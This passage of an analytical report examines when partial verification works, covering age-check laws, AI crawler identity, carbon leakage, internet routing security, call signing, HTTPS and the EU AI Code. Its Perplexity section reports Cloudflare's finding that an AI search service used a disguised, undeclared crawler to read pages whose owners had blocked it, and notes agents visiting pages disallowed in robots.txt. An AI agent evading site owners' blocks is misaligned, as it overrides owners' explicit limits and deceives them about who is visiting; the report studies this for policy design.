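A regulator who counted local visits to compliant sites would see a drop of 50 hours, because VPN users would appear to be somewhere else. But 40 of those 50 hours continued, so s is 80%, much higher than the 31% from the search data, which can't track people who kept using Pornhub through a VPN. If displaced viewing is as harmful as before, the real reduction in harm is a fifth of the apparent one. If it is more than 1.25 times as harmful, the laws increased total harm. Critics had warned that people would end up on more dangerous sites, but Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to sites outside the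 top 25, which is some evidence against a high m.

The panel contains no minors' devices, so the people known to have moved were adults, whom the laws allowed to watch. As in the example of the unchecked channel, a site can't treat a VPN user as a probable child when so many adults use VPNs to avoid showing identification. The indirect evidence about children is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But desktop viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without them.

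The two routes around the laws need different remedies. Brown and colleagues discuss a proposal to have phones and computers store a user's verified age and send it to adult sites. That could stop people from using a VPN to avoid the check, but it would not stop them from visiting a site that ignores the law.

### Perplexity and the undeclared crawlers

The best-documented case with AI agents began when some of Cloudflare's customers complained that the AI search company Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how Cloudflare tested this. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and gave each one a robots.txt file, in which a site asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. It also set up rules that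 blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers.

When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about these domains, the answers described their contents in detail. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from a client that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used network addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared user agent and attributed another 3 to 6 million to the undeclared client. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling both when robots.txt disallowed it and when it met a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

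Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) argued that the company's agents are not crawlers, because they fetch a page only when a user's question requires it, and Perplexity does not store the page or train on it. Separately, it objected that Cloudflare had blamed Perplexity for the traffic of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also complained that Cloudflare had not explained its methods well enough for anyone to check the attribution.

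The test is good evidence that Perplexity could obtain pages whose owners had blocked its declared crawlers. In its reply, Perplexity did not explain how. According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity also did not deny bypassing robots.txt, and instead argued that a site that would show a page to a person should show it to that person's agent.

The scale of the undeclared crawling remains in dispute. Undeclared requests equalled between 12% and 30% of declared ones by Cloudflare's count, but about 0.2% by Perplexity's figure for BrowserBase. The test domains can't settle this, because a few test questions would need only a few requests, which could easily have been among the 45,000 that Perplexity acknowledged. Cloudflare says it identified the undeclared crawler with machine learning and network signals, but has not published enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis. Both companies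 had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity needs access to pages.

Even if Cloudflare's count is right, it is not enough to calculate s, which also requires knowing how many declared requests sites had blocked and how many of the undeclared requests Perplexity would have made anyway.

Cloudflare found that when it blocked the undeclared crawler too, Perplexity tried to answer from other websites instead, and the answers were less specific. For an owner who wants to keep a page's details out of AI answers, m is below 1 in this case.

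### What is known about blocking and charging crawlers

No study from 2026 appears to have measured whether blocking or charging declared crawlers increases undeclared traffic. The results from Chen and colleagues show how much an operator could gain by disguising its crawler, but not how many operators have done so. Payment demands are also still rare, making up only 3.9% of the refusals that AI identities received in the same study, so researchers have had little charging to observe.

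Evidence from companies that sell bot controls is mixed. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, describes a media company protected by Akamai that began deliberately slowing AI training crawlers in July 2025. The crawlers did not switch to evasive techniques, and most soon reduced their visits, though Meta's and ByteDance's took longer. Emmons nevertheless argues that demand for the content shifts to disguised scrapers, which generate nearly three times as much traffic on Akamai's network as AI bots do. That ratio shows that disguised scrapers are common, but it does not establish that blocking caused this. The drop in visits is also inconclusive, because an AI company could stop crawling a site itself and buy the same pages from a scraping firm.

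TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) claims that publishers' controls helped push developers towards automated browsers, often through outside firms whose traffic looks human. As possible support, it reports that requests from Perplexity's declared crawlers fell by 19% in a quarter, and suggests that other firms' scrapers or disguised agents may have replaced them. The fall could also have happened because Perplexity needed fewer pages or stored them for longer. TollBit, which runs a system that charges AI companies for access, did not compare sites that introduced controls with similar sites that didn't.

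A crawler can ignore a site's request to stay away and still identify itself. PPC Land reports, citing TollBit's later European data, that ChatGPT-User and two other agents each visited disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had named them in robots.txt. Because those agents identified themselves, site owners could still recognize and block them.

A change at Cloudflare might provide a better test. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a default setting that blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising. It is due to apply to domains added from 15 September 2026, unless the owner opts out. Researchers could compare domains added shortly before that date with domains added shortly after. If blocking causes displacement, the later group should receive more undeclared agent traffic.

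To run that test, they would have to recognise undeclared agents, and a count that missed the best-disguised ones would underestimate displacement. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used fingerprinting to tell six kinds of agent apart from one another, from people and from older crawlers. Their classifier made no errors in its main test, but the data came from a website they had built for the purpose. The classifier was much less reliable when it had only three requests to analyse.

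### What carbon leakage adds

Climate policy has the most developed estimates of displacement. If Europe makes its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, some production may move to countries where emissions are free. Economists call this carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut in the countries with the policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, and if the new factory is dirtier, the rate already includes its extra emissions. The leakage rate therefore corresponds to the product sm, not to s alone.

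In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. The estimates were typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. A policy that cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes would cut global emissions by 86 tonnes at the mean leakage rate and by 75 tonnes at 25%. Displacement would cancel the benefit only if leakage reached 100%.

By the same arithmetic, a verification scheme still reduces harm when bad actors go elsewhere, unless sm is at least 1. But a small reduction may not justify the burden on everyone who has to comply. It is much less clear that the age laws, with an s of 80% among adults, are worthwhile than that a typical climate policy is.

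The 14% figure is a poor guide to AI agents, because moving steel production abroad takes years and a lot of money, whereas an agent's operator can change the name it declares in seconds. Large stocks of AI chips are more like steelworks in this respect. The carbon estimates also come from simulations of the world economy, so they depend on assumptions about how easily trade adjusts. A 2019 study of actual trade data by Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing, but carbon prices had been low and many factories had received free permits.

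Governments can reduce leakage by charging for the emissions behind imported goods. Suppose a tonne of European steel costs €600 to make and causes two tonnes of emissions, priced at €80 each. The steel then costs €760, and buyers will prefer foreign steel at €650. If the importer must pay €160 for the same amount of emissions, the foreign steel costs €810, and moving production abroad no longer saves money. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, estimates that included such a border charge had a mean leakage rate of 6%. After they allowed for other differences between the studies, the charge lowered leakage by about six percentage points.

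Border charges don't remove leakage altogether. When Europe burns less fuel, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more, which a charge on imported steel doesn't prevent. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The European Union began applying a charge of this kind to imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser in January 2026. An importer without verified emissions figures pays according to default values.

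Websites that refuse or charge declared agents but admit disguised ones give the disguised agents an advantage, much as Europe would favour foreign steel if it taxed only its own. A site could remove part of that advantage by applying the same limits to undeclared automated visitors. However, while customs officers can see a shipment of steel, a site can apply the limits only to the agents it recognises.

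## When partial coverage reduces harm and when one holdout undoes it

Even if nobody moves to an unchecked channel, the value of checking 90% of actors depends on how their harms combine. Checking them can prevent most of the total harm if each actor does a little, but if a single actor could cause a disaster, one unchecked actor may be enough to cause it.

Economists have studied the same difference in how people contribute to a common defence. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on work Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983, describes three cases using the example of a city wall. Under "total effort", the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. Under "weakest link", it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under "best shot", there are several walls and only the highest matters.

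Card fraud by AI agents is close to the total-effort case, because each fraudulent purchase a shop blocks saves one customer's money whatever happens elsewhere. Scraping is mostly similar, since halving the number of crawlers roughly halves the load on a server. But a publisher that wants to keep an article secret is closer to the weakest-link case, because one crawler can copy it and pass it on. A hidden training run that could end in catastrophe is even closer to that case. HiddenLayer's discovery of the fake OpenAI repository is an example of the best-shot case, because it protected later visitors to Hugging Face whether or not anyone else was looking.

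In Varian's model, the parties also have different incentives to contribute in these cases. Under total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs contributes all the effort, and the others free-ride. Under weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the system is, because nobody benefits from doing more than that party does. A larger group is more likely to include a party with little to gain, so adding members makes the system less reliable. Members of a weakest-link scheme may therefore do better to pay for a holdout to join than to improve their own checks.

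### A hundred actors

If 100 actors each have a 1% chance of causing a harmful incident this year, the expected number of incidents is 1.0, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If 90 of them join a verification scheme that cuts each member's risk by 80%, their risk falls to 0.2% each, and the expected number of incidents falls to 90 × 0.002 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.28. The chance of at least one falls to 24%.

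If the expected number of incidents without the scheme is still 1.0 but the ten holdouts account for 91% of it, each holdout has a 9.1% chance of causing an incident and each of the 90 members has a 0.1% chance. The same scheme then lowers the expected number only to 0.93.

| Distribution of risk | Who joins | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Nobody | 1.00 | 63% |
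| Equal | Any 90 | 0.28 | 24% |
| Ten actors carry 91% | Nobody | 1.00 | 65% |
| Ten actors carry 91% | The other 90 | 0.93 | 62% |
| Ten actors carry 91% | Those ten | 0.27 | 24% |

Signing up the ten riskiest actors achieves as much as signing up 90 average ones. The proportional fall in expected incidents equals the joiners' share of the total risk multiplied by the proportion by which the scheme cuts their risk. If a scheme covers 90% of actors and cuts their risk by 80%, expected incidents fall by 72% (0.9 × 0.8) when those actors carry 90% of the total risk, but by only 7% (0.09 × 0.8) when they carry 9% of it.

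The expected number of incidents is the main measure for fraud, but for a catastrophe the chance of at least one incident matters more, and that chance grows over time. If the risks stay the same every year, the chance of at least one incident within five years is 75% with the 90 equal-risk members in the scheme and 99% without them. The scheme would give people more time to act, which helps only if they use it.

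The example also treats incidents as independent accidents, but a deliberate actor can look for the gap. If 99 of 100 chip distributors check their customers, a smuggler only needs to find the one that doesn't. Coverage still reduces smuggling, because the search takes time and the last distributor may not have enough chips, but by much less than 99%.

### Secure routing with half the internet

Internet routing is a well-studied case in which partial adoption achieves little. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. The basic protocol doesn't check these announcements, so a network can attract other networks' traffic by announcing a false route.

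There are two main defences. With origin validation, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record. With path validation, every network along a route signs the announcement, so the recipient can check the whole path.

Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, simulated what path validation would add if only some networks adopted it. They used a map of 39,056 networks from September 2012. In each simulated attack, one network falsely claimed a direct link to another, and they calculated which route every other network would choose. They measured security as the share of networks that still chose a genuine route, averaged over many pairs of attackers and targets.

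The study assumed that origin validation was already in place everywhere. That alone kept at least 60% of networks on a genuine route, because the attacker had to add itself to the path. This made the false route one step longer, and networks prefer short routes.

The benefit of adding path validation depended on how operators ranked security against cost and route length. Lychev and colleagues drew on a survey of 100 operators, 29 of whom did not answer this question:

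| Where security ranks | Operators who chose this | Most networks that any deployment could protect |
|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Below cost, above length | 20% | 89% |
| Below both | 41% | 75% |

Under the most popular policy, path validation could add at most 15 percentage points to the 60%, whichever networks adopted it. Realistic deployments added less. When the 13 largest networks and their small customers (about 20% of all networks) adopted it, the average gain when those networks were attacked was under 0.2 points unless operators ranked security first. When half of all networks adopted it and operators ranked security first, the gain across all targets was about 24 points.

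The attacker can avoid forging a signature by announcing the false route in the old, unsigned way. Networks that have adopted path validation still have to accept unsigned routes, or they would lose contact with every network that hasn't adopted it. They may then choose an unsigned route over a signed one if it is cheaper or shorter. In one example, a web-hosting company had a fully signed route through a provider that it paid, but switched to the false route because it came through a network that exchanged traffic with the company for free. A company that prefers signed AI models but accepts an unsigned one when it is smaller or faster would be vulnerable in the same way.

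Fully signed routes are also rare, because every network on the route must have adopted the system. If half of all networks adopted it at random, only one in sixteen routes through four networks would be fully signed.

Adoption could even harm bystanders. In another example, a provider adopted path validation and switched from a two-step route to a signed one with five steps. This made the genuine route longer than the attacker's for one of its customers, a Polish internet company that had not adopted the system, so the company chose the attacker's route. Lychev and colleagues found that adoption protected bystanders more often than it harmed them.

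### Why origin validation has done better

Origin validation has since spread widely. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reports that by May 2024 signed records covered a majority of routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a figure of 67% for all address blocks in July 2026. Much of the recent growth came from China, where coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. But a high national figure can mean very little. North Korea's coverage is 100%, for example, because all four of its IPv4 address blocks have signed records.

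Publishing a record protects nobody unless other networks reject the announcements that conflict with it. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that operators tend to publish first because the risk is low, and put off filtering because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. To measure who filters, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RScope*, published records that made the announcement of their own test addresses look false. They showed these records to one checking server at a time and watched which networks lost contact with the addresses. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 (13%) were protected. Only 1,127 of those filtered for themselves, and the rest relied on a provider. When Comcast filtered the test route, 94 networks lost contact at the same moment.

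Even so, Kentik finds that false announcements of this kind rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them. Large networks help much more here than in the path-validation simulations, where networks only ranked signed routes against unsigned ones. A network that filters discards a false route, so customers that rely on that network never receive the route. The filtering network can also check the record without help from other networks on the path. An attacker can't remove the record because it sits in a public registry, much like a declared scope that software could look up.

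Origin validation does not stop an attacker who puts the rightful network at the end of a false path, the attack Lychev and colleagues simulated. A newer system addresses this by having each network publish a list of its providers. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such lists for about 0.5% of networks in early 2026, and Ipregistry gives 2.5% for July.

### A phone call that loses its signature

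American phone companies sign calls with STIR/SHAKEN, a system meant to stop fraudsters from faking the number on the recipient's screen. The caller's company signs a statement of the calling number and adds a grade (A, B or C) for how much it knows about the caller and the caller's right to use that number. The statement travels with the call through any companies in between, and the recipient's company checks it. A 2019 federal law required companies to introduce the system by June 2021.

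The signature can travel only over networks that use internet technology. One stretch of older equipment along the route strips it out, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's proposal *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025). Everyone after that point receives an unsigned call, even if their own equipment is modern. If calls pass through four companies and each passes on 90% of the signatures it receives, only about 66% of signatures reach the recipient.

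The FCC cites an estimate that 42.8% of calls arrived with a signature in the six months to January 2025. The rest included calls that were never signed and calls that lost their signature on the way. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), by the telecoms software company TransNexus, gives a share of 54.8%, the highest the company has recorded, five years after the deadline. Signing rates differ widely between large and small carriers. TNS (2026), which sells call-protection services, reports that the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, compared with 17.5% for smaller carriers.

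The loss also hurts participating companies. The FCC says it often negates the value of what they have spent on signing and leads other companies to label legitimate calls as spam. Congress allowed companies that depend on older equipment to delay signing until a suitable alternative was available. In 2025 the FCC proposed to require an alternative for these networks. One existing method sends the signature separately over the internet, so the old equipment doesn't have to carry it.

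When a call arrives with its signature, the grade helps indicate whether it is a robocall. TransNexus classified 1.6% of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-graded ones. But companies grade their own customers' calls, and the ten with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes stricter grading, as well as measures to cut off companies that enable illegal calls.

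Signed AI agents face a milder version of this problem. A proxy can strip the signature from an agent's web request, but the website often chose that proxy and can fix the problem, whereas a phone company can't replace the equipment of an unrelated carrier earlier in a call's route.

### How encryption spread across the web

HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, went from minority to near-universal use in about ten years. When Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, opened to the public in December 2015, Firefox loaded fewer than 40% of pages over HTTPS. That share reached about 58% by June 2017 and 81% by February 2020. In Chrome on Windows, the share passed 95% by 2023.

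Before Let's Encrypt, a site owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt automated the process. The site's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value, which the software places at a specified address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it takes this as evidence that the applicant controls the site and issues a certificate, typically valid for 90 days. The software then renews the certificate automatically.

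Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on sites that did not use HTTPS. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. By then most pages used HTTPS, so the warning was uncommon enough for people to notice. If Chrome had done this in 2015, most pages would have carried the warning.

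It is hard to say how much of the growth came from free certificates and how much from warnings. Google also began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014, and many hosting companies switched on encryption for all their customers.

HTTPS had two advantages over secure routing and signed calls. Each site that adopted it immediately protected its own visitors, whatever other sites did. Every major browser could already check certificates, so a new adopter did not have to wait for anyone to start checking.

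### Is there a Let's Encrypt for agents?

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, conclude that agent identity has no equivalent of Let's Encrypt. They argue that the technical standards are mature, but that there is no widely trusted issuer and no single party has the authority or the funding model to create one. Companies can issue credentials to agents on their own platforms but have no incentive to do so for agents that people host themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise an issuer, but none has taken on the task.

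Web Bot Auth and Let's Encrypt already provide part of the answer. Web Bot Auth identifies operators by their web addresses, and Let's Encrypt issues a free certificate for any address an operator controls.

Reid and colleagues have a harder goal, because they also want credentials to connect an agent with an accountable person or organisation. A program can test whether someone controls a website by looking for a random value, but it can't establish who is responsible for an agent that way. Without that connection, one person can create a crowd of agents. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A free, automatic issuer that relied only on that kind of test would give every agent in such a crowd a valid credential.

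Reid and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to tell every checker when an issuer withdraws a credential. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which they think works poorly for long-running agents. Websites also run for years, and their software renews short-lived certificates automatically, which gives some reason for optimism.

Agents also lack an equivalent of the browser makers, a few companies that could show a warning to nearly every web user. Site owners cared about the warning because they wanted those visitors. Cloudflare and similar companies could put comparable pressure on agent operators, but only at the sites they protect. A free issuer would make signing easier, but operators would have little reason to sign until more sites treated signed agents differently.

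### When partial coverage is worth having

Partial coverage helps most when the participants create much of the risk. This can be true even if no malicious actor joins, because well-meaning companies can cause accidents. A few large AI developers may account for much of the accident risk from the most capable models, so a scheme covering only them could be valuable. It would do little about fraud by small operators who don't join.

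Partial coverage also helps when harms add up, because a holdout elsewhere cannot undo the benefit of each harm prevented. A shop that prevents 70% of its card fraud keeps that money even if the shop next door prevents none. But a treaty that prevents 70% of forbidden training runs may still fail at its purpose if one of the remaining runs causes a catastrophe.

Partial coverage also helps when two parties can protect themselves without waiting for anyone else. A user who knows NVIDIA's signing identity and checks one of its models gets the full benefit today. With limits on computing, however, a state that lets others monitor its chips mainly reassures those others. Its own safety depends on what they do in return, so each state has a reason to wait. For weakest-link cases, Varian recommends a standard of due care, under which a party pays for a failure only if it did less than the standard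 required. This gives each party a reason to do its share once the others do theirs, but there may be no court to enforce the standard between states.

Finally, coverage can free inspectors to focus on the actors who remain outside. In the example where ten holdouts carry 91% of the risk, the scheme directly prevents only 7% of expected incidents. But suppose inspectors had been visiting each of the 100 actors once a year, and credentials can now replace the visits to the 90 members. The inspectors can then visit each holdout ten times a year. If that halves the holdouts' risk, expected incidents fall from 0.93 to 0.47, a much larger gain than the credentials achieved directly. This requires inspectors to know who the ten holdouts are. NVIDIA could list the cloud companies that bought its chips and are not reporting their locations, but an online shop has no such list of the operators behind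 its unsigned visitors.

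## How to treat a party that shows no credential

The online shop has to do something with each unsigned visitor, and the right choice depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the probability of harm. Let L be the loss from admitting a harmful visitor, V the loss from refusing a harmless one, and p the probability that this visitor is harmful. On average, admitting the visitor costs pL and refusing costs (1 − p)V. Refusing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)V, which rearranges to:

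refuse if p > V / (V + L)

If L = 9V, the shop loses as much from one harmful visitor as from nine wrongly refused customers, and the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example, 5% of agent operators are harmful and none of those sign. When half of the harmless operators sign, an unsigned operator has a 9.5% chance of being harmful, so the shop should admit it. When 90% of them sign, the chance rises to 34.5%, so the shop should refuse it.

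In the first of these decisions, admitting and refusing unsigned operators lead to nearly equal losses. Of 1,000 operators, 475 harmless and 50 harmful ones have no signature. A shop loses 50 × 9V = 450V if it admits them all and 475V if it refuses them all, so the wrong choice adds only 25V to its loss. When 90% of harmless operators sign, only 95 harmless ones are unsigned, and refusing loses 95V while admitting still loses 450V. The two losses are equal when 52.6% of harmless operators sign, leaving 450 unsigned.

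A shop that can't estimate how many harmless operators sign can still put a ceiling on the chance that an unsigned operator is harmful. The ceiling is q/(1 − s), where q is the share of all operators that are harmful and s is the share that sign. If 5% of operators are harmful and fewer than half of all operators sign, the chance is below 10%, and the shop can admit unsigned operators without knowing anything more.

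For a riskier action, such as buying on credit, L might be 99V and the threshold 1%. The 5% share of harmful operators already exceeds that before the shop checks for a signature. Even a valid signature may not lower the risk enough. If half of the harmful operators sign along with 90% of the harmless ones, 25 of the 880 signed operators are harmful, or 2.8%, which is still above the threshold. The shop therefore needs safeguards on the action itself, whether or not credentials exist.

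The rule results in many wrongful refusals. At 34.5%, the shop turns away almost two harmless operators for each harmful one. The rule also depends on whose losses count. When a shop refuses a bot that checks prices for consumers, the shop may lose nothing, but the people who would have read the comparison do. A benefits office that wrongly refuses an application may leave someone without money for rent. If that harm is as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, V equals L and the threshold is 50%.

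### Options between admission and refusal

Most sites can do something other than admit or refuse. Suppose each operator places one order, and the shop can ask the customer to confirm it on a phone. Confirmation stops 80% of the harmful orders, and the inconvenience costs 0.1V for each harmless one. With L = 9V, the total costs for unsigned operators are:

| Policy for unsigned orders | Half of harmless operators sign | 90% sign |
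|---|---|---|
| Admit | 450V | 450V |
| Ask for confirmation | 137.5V | 99.5V |
| Refuse | 475V | 95V |

Confirmation is the cheapest policy whenever the probability of harm is between about 1.4% and 33%, so a shop with this middle option no longer needs to know whether the probability is 9.5% or 10.5%.

A lower rate limit helps against scraping and password guessing, which do more damage the more requests an agent makes, but it does not stop a single fraudulent order. Rate limits are easier to apply to signed traffic. Meunier and Major let a site count requests by the address where the operator publishes its keys, whereas an unsigned operator can spread its requests over many network addresses. They forbid a site to apply any policy to a claimed key address until it has verified the request with a key found there. Otherwise, an impostor could use up ChatGPT's allowance by naming ChatGPT's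 address.

The shop can also limit the loss by giving unsigned visitors less access, for example by letting them read product pages but not use the ordering interface. Or it can ask for other evidence, which changes the probability of harm. Suppose harmful operators are a tenth as likely as harmless ones to have an account with a long purchase history. An unsigned operator with such an account would then have a 5% chance of being harmful, down from 34.5%, which is low enough to admit it.

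Spending caps and reversible actions reduce L. If the shop delays dispatch for a day so that customers can cancel orders they never wanted, it might avoid 95% of the loss from a harmful order. A loss of 99V then becomes 4.95V, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 17%. A cap on each order works only if the shop also limits the number of orders, because otherwise an attacker will place more.

### Know Your Agent

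*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, recommends both checking an agent and limiting what it can do. When an agent brings evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. Before any important action, the service should also apply protections such as a spending cap, a new request for the person to confirm, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These protect the service when an agent brings no evidence.

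The briefing's diagram shows three checks for every consequential request. The service verifies the operator's signature, checks that the user's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and applies its own limits. If the request passes all three, the service acts and sends the user a receipt. If it fails any, the service politely refuses and gives a reason.

Loosemore writes "No signature, no entry" beside the first check. This conflicts with the rest of the briefing, where Loosemore warns that many agents may present no badge and advises services to handle their requests with proportionate limits, confirmation and redress. An agent in the customer's own browser can look just like the customer, so a service that demanded a signature for every consequential request would also shut out its human customers.

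The two pieces of advice are compatible if the slogan applies only to a separate channel for declared agents, such as the shop's ordering interface. Few people would use that channel, and the shop could expect most honest agents to sign. But an agent refused there can log in through the customer's browser and try again. The limits on that ordinary route must therefore be strong enough to handle unsigned agents, so the signature rule adds less security than it seems to. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person clicked the button. A confirmation in the same browser window is weak because the agent could click that too.

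Meunier and Major start from the opposite default. Their Web Bot Auth draft tells sites to keep handling unverified requests through their existing bot management, and says the draft itself gives them no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. This default suits a product page, where one more reader costs the shop almost nothing and L may well be smaller than V. Loosemore is mainly concerned with actions such as paying, cancelling a contract or claiming a benefit. A site can follow both by adding no new checks on reading and applying its protections for consequential actions to everyone.

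Under either approach, the recipient still has to judge the request itself, not just who sent it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same distinction. Credentials also don't help much when requests are legitimate but too numerous. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. Each objection came from someone entitled to object, so the municipality needed faster ways to handle them.

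### How a penalty changes the odds

The decision rule treats the probability of harm as fixed, but refusing unsigned operators changes who signs. Suppose the shop refuses all unsigned operators in the earlier case, where half of the harmless operators sign. Of the 475 harmless operators without a signature, 400 get one, at a cost of 0.1V each, and 75 can't or won't. If the harmful operators do nothing, 50 of the 125 still unsigned are harmful, or 40%, so the refusal now looks well justified even though the evidence beforehand did not quite justify it.

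The total cost seems to confirm this if harmful operators don't react to the policy. The shop refuses 75 harmless operators, which costs 75V, and the 400 new signers spend 40V between them, so the policy costs 115V, compared with 450V for admitting everyone. If 10 harmful operators sign and another 20 pass as human customers, those 30 cost the shop 270V. The total rises to 385V, and the policy saves 65V instead of 335V. If 10 more passed as human customers, the total would be 475V, more than the cost of admitting everyone.

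The shop might not notice, because it would see more signatures and fewer bad orders from unsigned agents, while the displaced fraud would appear in its figures for ordinary customers. It would also hear little from the 75 harmless operators it had shut out, such as independent researchers with reasons to stay anonymous.

### Introducing restrictions in stages

A site can avoid some of this damage by measuring before it restricts anything. For a few months, it could treat all visitors alike while recording who signs and what they do. During that time, it could also investigate a random sample of signed and unsigned visitors with equal care. It should estimate signing rates separately for each action and for small and large operators, because the average could be 90% even if only 10% of small operators sign.

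The site can then help operators who would sign if they could. A key costs nothing to create, so these operators mostly need working software, clear instructions and a test page that shows whether their signatures pass. The site should also make sure its own proxies aren't removing signatures. It needs to give operators who can't sign, or shouldn't have to, another free way to provide evidence.

The site can next announce a date after which it will refuse operators who don't sign. The announcement raises the signing rate before the site has refused anyone, and the site can contact some of the operators who still don't sign to find out why. But a date is not enough by itself. Five years after the deadline for American phone companies to introduce call signing, almost half of calls still arrived unsigned. The site could therefore also commit to a measured condition, such as waiting until at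 least 80% of known harmless operators sign, including the small ones.

Restrictions should start with the actions for which L is largest compared with V. Chrome's warnings about unencrypted pages followed this order, starting with pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. The site should also keep "unverified" separate from "missing", since many signatures will fail to verify only because their keys are poorly maintained, as happens on Maven.

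Finally, the site needs to let refused operators appeal to a person who can accept other evidence. Appeals also help the site measure its mistakes. If it refuses 200 operators, 40 appeal and 30 of those prove harmless, at least 15% of its refusals were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because some operators won't appeal and others won't realise that the site refused them. Someone seeking a benefit may need an answer within days, so urgent services need to decide appeals quickly or let the request go ahead provisionally.

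### AI developers that did not sign the EU's code

The European Union introduced its rules for general-purpose AI models in a similar order. Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office first tries technical discussions with a developer. If these aren't enough, it can demand information, evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce risks, impose a fine of up to 3% of global turnover, or have the model withdrawn.

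Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Those who don't sign it still have to meet their legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must show compliance by other adequate means and report what they have done, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. For signatories, the Office focuses on monitoring whether they follow the Code. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they could not carry out every commitment immediately.

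When a developer has not signed the Code, the Commission asks for other evidence of compliance. It can do this because the law also covers non-signatories, and because there are few enough developers of advanced models for officials to list them. An online shop has neither advantage. The Commission also considers each part of the Code separately. For example, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

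Meta was the best-known company to decline to sign the EU's AI Code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports Meta's objection that the Code would hold back innovation and was part of a mistaken European approach to AI. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It also listed xAI, which had signed only one chapter.

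Some dispute how voluntary the Code is. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The AI Office can easily justify asking non-signatories more questions, since it has less information about them. That is a weaker reason to fine them more for the same violation, because by the time it imposes a fine, the Office has established what the company did.

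The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be meeting the Code's three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). That is more than the number of signatories, so some recipients had probably not signed. The Commission did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so outsiders can't tell whether non-signatories faced more questions. No penalty for a non-signatory appears to be public as of early December 2026.

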